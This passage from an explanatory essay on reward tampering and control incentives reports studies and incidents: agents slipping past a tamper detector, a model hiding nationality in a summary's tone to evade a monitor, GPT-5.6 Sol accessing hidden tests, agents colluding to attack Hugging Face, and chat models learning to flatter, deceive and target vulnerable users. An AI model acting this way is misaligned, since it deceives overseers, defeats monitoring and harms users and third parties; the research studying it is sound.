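| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
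| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating their value first. The ordinary agent's recorded rewards were roughly 300 times their normal size, but it collected almost no apples. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably a side effect of walking around. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often than this agent did.

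Much of the improvement came from making the agents short-sighted. With Q-learning, choosing actions by approval one step at a time cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further, to 12%. Without decoupling, the short-sighted agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one.

Agents trained with decoupled approval collected 7% less than agents trained on the true reward when using the policy gradient, and 20% less when using Q-learning. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, which made the overseer close to perfect. Human overseers would make mistakes, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never see. The guarantee also fails when an action raises the score only if the overseer is asked about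 that same action, as when an agent persuades its overseer to approve of persuasion.

Simply penalising tampering worked badly. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that fired in 98% of episodes when tested on an ordinary agent not used in its training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The agent could still influence its reward through the blocks, and the penalty gave it an incentive to do so without being detected.

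### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on short-sightedness as the main safeguard. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point in the episode. MONA strengthens it only for what it earns at once:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

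Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has control incentives only on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, whereas an ordinary agent can have them on every later state and reward. MONA therefore removes all incentives to control later states and rewards, both wanted and unwanted. A Go program trained this way would have no incentive of its own to keep a group alive ten moves later. The overseer would have to supply that incentive by approving moves that protect the group.

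MONA addresses what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests, which another language model had checked for correctness but not for whether they covered enough cases. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on the good tests, although both models had received the same feedback.

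In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality gave the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow gave it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the summary's tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed one applicant from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances less favourably. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

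The third experiment was a grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one of the two boxes, which let it get both into the hole and earn the reward twice. Blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do its task well, but they still found a horizon at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

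The benefit disappears if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after the step. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the result of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model under training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Overseers therefore have to judge a step by whether it looks sensible beforehand, and give up the most accurate evidence about whether it worked.

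The performance lost in the first two experiments was reward that the designers never wanted the model to earn. In other tasks, the model could lose performance that the designers do want. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult if not impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it. They therefore do not recommend the method for present systems, in which people can still find and patch most reward hacks.

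MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding experiment, a model could have written a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected answers. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad step look good.

### Does reward become the goal?

All three designs change what an agent gains in training. A common objection is that a trained system need not care about reward. Reward during training makes whatever the system did beforehand more likely if the reward was high. This produces habits and perhaps some goals, but it does not require the system to have any idea of the reward, let alone value it. Suppose a wall had kept the agent on the grid away from the two value squares during training. The agent would have learned to fetch diamonds. If someone then removed the wall, it might walk past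 the squares, even though the diagram would now have a path through them.

The papers that propose these designs acknowledge much of this. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to the goal set by training and leave aside what a trained model ends up pursuing. Uesato and colleagues define an incentive as the direction in which training pushes a policy, and leave open how an agent will behave in new situations. They also found that feedback alone does not determine how often an agent tampers. With the same feedback, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12% when they left a statistical correction out of decoupled Q-learning. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a learned "character" might pursue reward hacks that MONA never encouraged.

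An accident in the loan experiment supports the objection. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model would have received more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept hiding it in the tone of its summaries, whereas a system that pursued reward for its own sake would have mentioned it. Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because the model seldom mentioned nationality before training, which left training with little to reinforce.

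The evidence on the other side comes from language models that cheat to raise their score. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, read the written reasoning of models that had cheated in its tests and found that they were aware the cheating went against the users' intentions. The chess study left open whether its models had misread the request, but that explanation does not fit these cases. According to The Decoder, METR has since documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies.

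These findings show that training can produce a strong tendency to satisfy whatever grades the work, and that this tendency carries over to new tasks. They do not show that models value reward for its own sake. Often the difference will not matter, because when there is a grader, a model that habitually looks for the grader's weak points behaves like one that wants reward. The difference matters when a model can gain something else by giving up its own score, a choice some of OpenAI's agents faced in July 2026.

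### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR estimates a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June, METR (2026) gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of handling the runs in which METR caught the model cheating.

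| Runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model tried to access hidden tests or hidden code that contained the expected answer.

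The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the measured performance depended mostly on whether METR allowed cheating, the unwanted kind of control. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but this is not a reliable measure of what the model can do without cheating. The figure could be too low because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on. It could also be too high, since any cheating METR failed to detect counts as success. Excluding the cheating runs doesn't help, because it leaves no runs for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

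METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

A lower rate of cheating in a later model would also be hard to interpret. METR writes that it might become more worried if cheating largely disappeared, because models could have learned to avoid detection. The agent that learned to move its blocks a little at a time shows how that could happen. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models on what they write while reasoning, since such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions.

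### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to obtain a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

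The agents were meant to influence the software:

$$\text{action} \longrightarrow \text{software} \longrightarrow \text{flag} \longrightarrow \text{score}$$

Many of them could not raise their score this way. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. If a task is impossible, nothing the agent does to the software can change the score. The diagram still admits the wanted incentive, but the agent doesn't have it, just as the gardener didn't in a town where it always rains. The only control incentives left are on other routes to the score.

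The agents soon worked out the flags without breaking into the software. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they spent most of their joint effort making a false success look genuine. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data held by Hugging Face, and METR judged this to be the main motive for the attack. OpenAI instead says the search for solutions was a primary driver, though it also describes agents that had the right flag but kept working for days because they were worried about the grader. METR's reading seems better for agents on impossible tasks, because many of those agents were already confident that no solution existed.

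OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent could have submitted the flag and passed, so the attack did not improve its score. The case shows that an agent can intend to influence something without having a control incentive on it. The agents intended to influence the scorer's verdict on how they had obtained the flag because they believed it mattered, but they had no control incentive on that verdict because it did not exist in the real system. An analyst with a correct diagram of that system would have expected them to submit the flag and stop, and would have needed a diagram of what the agents believed to predict the attack.

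Their conduct is also hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own reward. Some ran experiments for the group that put their own task at risk. Some of these had little to lose, because other agents recruited those that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But METR also found that agents joined the attack out of a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. A few read what the others were doing and refused.

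OpenAI traces these tendencies to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and grading code, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in July. It believes the unauthorised communication developed from training in which it had let agents work together. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

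In later tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The task was the same, so a single fixed goal of maximising reward would not easily explain so large a change. The behaviour looks more like a set of habits that some settings bring out and others suppress.

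One of OpenAI's remedies is to train models with graders that reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives the agent a legitimate way to score well on tasks that previously offered none, but the size of the reward is hard to set. Suppose that solving a task earns 1, reporting it as impossible earns *r*, and cheating earns 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. On an impossible task, an agent that maximises its score will report honestly only if *r* is greater than *q*. But if the grader can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, the agent will also give up on every solvable task where its chance of success is below *r*. If cheating works half the time, *r* must exceed 0.5 to prevent it, so the agent will abandon any task it has less than an even chance of solving. A better-protected scorer lowers *q*, so a smaller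 reward for stopping is enough and the agent keeps its incentive to attempt hard tasks.

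## Question-answering and recommendation systems that change what they predict

A system that makes predictions may not need to tamper with how people measure its work to earn more reward, because it can change the events it predicts. A forecast may come true because people read it and act on it. A program that recommends posts predicts what each user will click on, and the posts it shows may change what the user likes. The system earns the same reward for an accurate prediction whether it foresaw the event or caused it.

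### Answers that make themselves true

In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that only answers questions. Its answers can have large effects, even though it seems safer than a system that acts in the world because it has no other means of influence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a share price. Traders who see the prediction will act on it, which may make it wrong. A prediction that a company will go bankrupt can cause the bankruptcy by scaring off investors.

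If the system earns its reward for correct answers that people read, the diagram has two paths:

$$\text{answer} \longrightarrow \text{reward}$$

$$\text{answer} \longrightarrow \text{world} \longrightarrow \text{reward}$$

The designers want the system to predict the world accurately, but it gets just as much reward for changing the world so that its answers come true. The diagram admits a control incentive on the world, according to the path test.

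Suppose a system that earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one is asked whether a bank will fail this month. If nobody reads the answer, the bank fails with probability 0.1. If people read "no", the answer reassures depositors and the probability drops to 0.05. If they read "yes", they withdraw their money and it rises to 0.99. Answering "no" earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, and answering "yes" earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The optimal policy is therefore to answer "yes", which makes the bank almost certain to fail. To test for the control incentive, we keep the answer "yes" but let the bank fare as it would have after a "no". The expected reward falls from 0.98 to −0.90.

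In this example, giving either answer helps make it true, and the system picks the one for which this works more reliably. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even a system that only tries to be correct may in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. A system that maximised its accuracy over the long term would have a further reason to make the world more predictable.

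Training on historical data does not reward this behaviour, because no answer can change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes ways it could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical data to seek a high score, and then move to a setting where it knows its answers affect the outcome. Both are hypothetical, and a model that had only learned good forecasting habits might do neither.

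### Never scoring an answer that people read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. They assumed the worst case, in which some answer would persuade readers to release the system from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the system off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to give that answer, but also its reason to answer well.

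Their *counterfactual oracle* gets around this with a random event that they call an erasure. With some small probability, the operators hide the answer from everyone. An automated scorer waits until the outcome is known, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. In all other cases the system receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

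where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and *o* is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. Only erasures affect the reward, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Everitt and colleagues explain the design with a diagram for each mode. When people read the answer, an arrow runs from the answer to the world, but no arrow reaches the reward, which is 0 whatever happens. When the scorer grades the answer, the world affects the reward, but the answer can't affect the world. The system therefore never has both the ability to influence the world and an incentive to do so in the same mode. In the bank example, an unread "no" earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and an unread "yes" earns −0.8, so the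 system answers "no" however rare erasures are, and people who read that answer leave their money in the bank.

A single diagram covering both modes would be misleading. It would need arrows from answer to world and from world to reward, which together form a path, so the path test would admit a control incentive that the system never has. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) avoids this by drawing two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and connecting only the second to the reward.

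### What the oracle costs

The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody could use. If one in 20 answers is erased, 1,000 questions yield 950 usable answers and 50 graded ones. Making erasures rarer leaves more usable answers but slows learning. After an erasure, the operators can't simply ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

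The scorer also has to be able to check the answer without help from anyone who has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone still tries the treatment when the answer is erased before anyone sees it.

Even an oracle that makes no errors when its predictions go unread can be wrong once they are published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions, but not on the published ones. A system graded on published predictions would search for a number that stays correct after publication,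 which for this company is 10.5.

Whether this error matters depends on why people ask. An investor wants to know the actual profit. Someone asking about future disasters may prefer a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer, because *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a good warning turns out false once people have acted on it. That paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the system's own planning model. The operators then receive every answer, but they rely on the model being right about a world in which nobody reads the answers.

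Other designs let people read the answers that earn reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of answers, none of which could plausibly persuade anyone to release it. Every answer provides feedback, but the oracle can still choose a self-fulfilling one, such as naming a share that rises because investors read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors. If each earns its own score minus its rival's, ruining the bank to make its fate more certain raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains.

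A more recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a system that accounts for the effects of its predictions and looks for ones that remain accurate after publication. If there are several, the system chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the bank, a 5% risk and a 99% risk would both be accurate once announced. Choosing between them means deciding what should happen to the bank, so the system uses the explicit criteria to choose, not the score.

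### A recommender that earns clicks

A recommender differs from an oracle in that its users must see what it produces, or it can't earn anything. Carey and colleagues model one that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks over some period. It starts with an estimate of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the clicks directly, and they also affect the user's later opinions, which affect further clicks:

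$$\text{posts} \longrightarrow \text{clicks}$$

$$\text{posts} \longrightarrow \text{later opinions} \longrightarrow \text{clicks}$$

In the diagram, the recommender can have control incentives on the clicks and on the user's later opinions, but not on the original opinions, which the posts come too late to affect. The designers want the recommender to earn clicks by finding posts that suit the user, not by making the user easier to please. Carey and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the recommender an incentive to make users more emotional.

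Although the designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, they can change the recommender's reward to the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The unwanted incentive then disappears because no arrow leads from the later opinions to the utility. Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2021 version of the example that the recommender still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it has a reason to show posts that the user would like.

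The redesign gives up some real clicks. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, who also wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives an example in which a recommender lines up five posts and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4. After clicking on one panda post, the user likes pandas so much that they click on every later one.

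Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. The redesigned recommender does not account for the new fondness for pandas, so it predicts that each panda post will keep only 40% of the remaining users.

| Posts shown | Clicks predicted from original opinions | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
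| Five about pandas | 0.66 | 2.00 |

A recommender rewarded for actual clicks shows the pandas, while the redesigned one shows the cats. The redesigned recommender loses about half the clicks, and all of the lost clicks depended on changing the user's tastes. The commenter describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, in which the recommender changes opinions less than maximising clicks would require.

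Building the redesigned recommender requires a prediction model that leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest assuming that posts don't affect each other, or training the model on users who have each seen only one post. The commenter objects that the assumption is false in practice and that showing one post per user leaves very little data. The resulting recommendations could be much worse for both profit and user satisfaction. It would also be hard to estimate one person's original opinions from past clicks. A company would probably have to group similar users together, which would make it harder to distinguish a user's opinions before the posts from those after.

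### Opinions that change anyway

The redesigned recommender has no incentive to change opinions, but the posts it shows can still change them. If every available post would change the user's mind about something, opinions will change whatever the recommender chooses. They can also change when harmless posts are available. Suppose the user clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. The redesigned recommender now predicts 1.16 clicks from pandas and 0.97 from cats, so it shows the pandas, and 55% of users develop the new taste. In the original example, the recommender with the unwanted incentive changed the tastes of only 40%.

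Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raise a deeper objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They argue that the redesigned system may still behave as though it had the incentive. Their example is a mobile game whose matchmaking algorithm earns money when players buy weapons. The algorithm pairs a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys one.

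The redesign rewards the algorithm for the purchases that players would make if they still ranked the weapons as they did at first. This works when the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches the player the same thing about sword fighting. Under the original ranking, the player would then buy the longsword either way, so the algorithm gains nothing by showing off the more expensive one.

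Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a mace, which takes different skills. The choice of opponent now changes what the player learns as well as how the player ranks the weapons.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal (original ranking put back) | Never observed |

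The algorithm has to predict the purchase in the last row, but its data contain no such players. If it has learned that people buy the weapon they rank higher, it predicts a longsword and the redesign works. If it has learned that people buy the weapon they know how to use, it predicts a mace and goes on pairing new players with mace-wielders. The data fit both rules. If the data do contain a few such players, they may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and likes the look of the mace. The algorithm would then generalize from the artist to every player.

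The player's skill is a proxy for the ranking, the danger Carey and colleagues warned of when they proposed the recommender. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, they agreed that a system without the incentive may still influence the variable as a side effect. One response in the discussion was that this understates the problem, because the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

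One suggestion made with the panda example was to protect the player's skill in the same way as the ranking. Designers could go on to protect every channel through which a match affects purchases, but each step would make the algorithm less able to sell anything. According to the same source, if they went far enough, picking opponents at random would be simpler. Making a Go program indifferent to its stones has the same result.

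The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem of missing data because some of its answers really are erased before anyone reads them. Erasure is random, so it carries no information about the question or the answer, and the oracle can learn from these cases what happens when nobody reads its answer. The matchmaking algorithm has to model its counterfactual world without such cases, because nobody has a way to erase a player's change of mind while leaving the new skill in place.

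### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the recommender's redesign in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into a *robust* part, which the agent may use freely, and a *delicate* part. A variable is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no acceptable way to rank them. Another is a market price that the law forbids traders to manipulate.

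Call the delicate part Z. The designers choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and train the agent to pick the action *a* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}\,\right]$$

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action *a* and then followed its policy π, while the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have after the default action. The test for a control incentive lets only one variable respond to a different action, whereas this objective lets everything respond except Z. In the model the agent optimises, its action has no path to Z, so the agent has no control incentive on Z.

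To compute the objective, designers need an estimate of how Z would have developed. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Several methods from earlier sections are special cases of this approach. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function holds that function fixed, and in decoupled approval the default is a second action drawn from the agent's own policy.

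Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable. The researchers also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, a penalty the agents never saw.

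| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up the nine-tenths of the reward that it could have earned only by barging. But it isn't trying to keep the person dry, and it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason or because the agent made a random move. An agent that had learned never to use that path would have done worse in those cases.

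The second test used a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more likely to return. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic. Neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

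Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They selected networks by a score that ignored changes in preferences. All three ways of estimating how preferences would naturally develop slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though simulating a default policy worked slightly better. Loyalty changed as much as before, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer.

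Removing the incentive to change preferences reduced performance much less here than in the ice-cream example, because recommending well did not depend on changing them. Preferences still drifted, even when a program chose articles at random, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it causes more drift than random selection even if it has no incentive to change preferences.

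The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But these beliefs are not stable if the posts a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise that user. A single bad outcome can show that a variable is unstable, but nobody can prove in advance that it is stable.

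Designers also need to know the causal graph and observe the delicate variable, which is hard when it is a belief. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the objective. Today's recommendation may bring a user back tomorrow, which leads to more clicks and also to more posts that change the user's tastes. The objective counts the clicks from that visit but not the change in tastes, so measuring it would require the same user both to come back and to stay away. A simulation can run both cases, but for real users, designers have to rely on assumptions about what would have happened. They also have to decide which influences are legitimate when they choose which variables to call delicate.

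### Field experiments with engagement ranking

Social media platforms largely rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. It has been hard to establish whether this changes users' attitudes. In experiments with Meta, researchers changed several features of Facebook and Instagram, for instance by restoring a chronological feed or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a measurable effect on polarisation.

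Newer experiments have found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to bridge political divides or one that added news from reliable sources.

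Across the five alternatives, an index of hostility towards the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The researchers expect a platform could achieve more, since their extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted. Only 55% of the people who installed the extension stayed long enough and answered enough questions to be counted, although the researchers found no sign that this biased the comparison.

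The effect on engagement was small and varied by platform. Stray and colleagues found that active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

Piccardi and colleagues used the same technique in a shorter experiment on X. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving hostile partisan posts up the feed increased polarisation, and moving them down reduced it.

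*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment that compared X's own ranking with a chronological feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to X's ranking engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change, and neither switch affected hostility between the parties. One possible explanation is that the ranking's effect on opinions persists after users stop seeing it. If so, correcting a recommender's objective would not undo its earlier effects.

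These experiments are evidence for the arrow from posts to opinions. A control incentive also requires an arrow from the changed opinions to later engagement, and training that takes that engagement into account. A ranking system that only predicts the next click is short-sighted, like an agent trained with MONA, and would shift opinions only as a side effect. The experiments do not show which kind of system the platforms run. If the shifts are side effects, rewarding the system for clicks predicted from users' original opinions would do little to prevent them.

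Engagement ranking also appears to show people something other than what they say they want. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political posts that the platform recommended. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had participants choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with, rather than opposite to, the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. This suggests that clicks are a poor measure of those values, though people may want more from a feed than the values they would pick from a list. A recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions would have the same fault, because it would still choose posts by their clicks.

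## Chat assistants trained on user feedback

A chat assistant's developer can ask users directly what they like, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, whereas a recommender has to infer it from clicks. An assistant rewarded for good ratings has an incentive to solve the user's problem, but also to flatter users or steer them towards whatever they will rate well. In most of the earlier cases, the wanted and unwanted incentives were to control different variables, such as stones and a server. Here both are incentives to change the user's state of mind, so someone has to decide which changes are welcome, and the user's own answer may depend on what the assistant has already said.

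### One path for help and flattery

Users have to read a reply before they can rate it, so any effect the reply has on the rating runs through their minds:

$$\text{reply} \longrightarrow \text{user's state of mind} \longrightarrow \text{rating}$$

The middle node represents what the user believes, wants and feels. A good explanation of fractions changes what a pupil believes, kind words change how a grieving person feels, and sound reasons to quit may change what a smoker wants. An assistant with no incentive to influence the user's state of mind would have no reason to explain, comfort or advise well.

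If designers used a path-specific objective to ignore any effect through the user's state of mind, every reply would get the same score, and a clear explanation would earn no more than gibberish. This drawback is smaller when a developer can check the result without asking the user, as with a program that has to pass tests. The objective would not work for a travel booking rated by the user, because the user rates what they believe happened.

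A more selective method might hold only part of the user's mind fixed when scoring a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for an opinion on a faulty business plan. The rating is 3, plus 1 if the user comes to understand the fault and plus 2 if the user feels proud. Pointing out the fault gets 4 and praising the plan gets 5, so the assistant praises the plan. If the score excludes any change in pride, criticism still gets 4 but praise gets only 3.

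This fixes the example, but it removes the assistant's reason to word its criticism kindly. Most criticism affects both a user's understanding and their pride, so the developer would also have little data on how users rate replies that affect only one. The matchmaking algorithm's designers had the same difficulty with players' skills and their ranking of weapons.

### Training on simulated ratings

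In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, and training then made it more likely to give replies like those rated well and less likely to give replies like those rated badly. They built four settings with about 128,000 different opening situations.

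| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

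The model behaved well in most of these settings before training, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family did the same. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model did not need to plan far ahead. Making it short-sighted, as MONA does, would not have removed the incentive, because flattery brings an immediate reward.

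In these runs, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Only the "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible.

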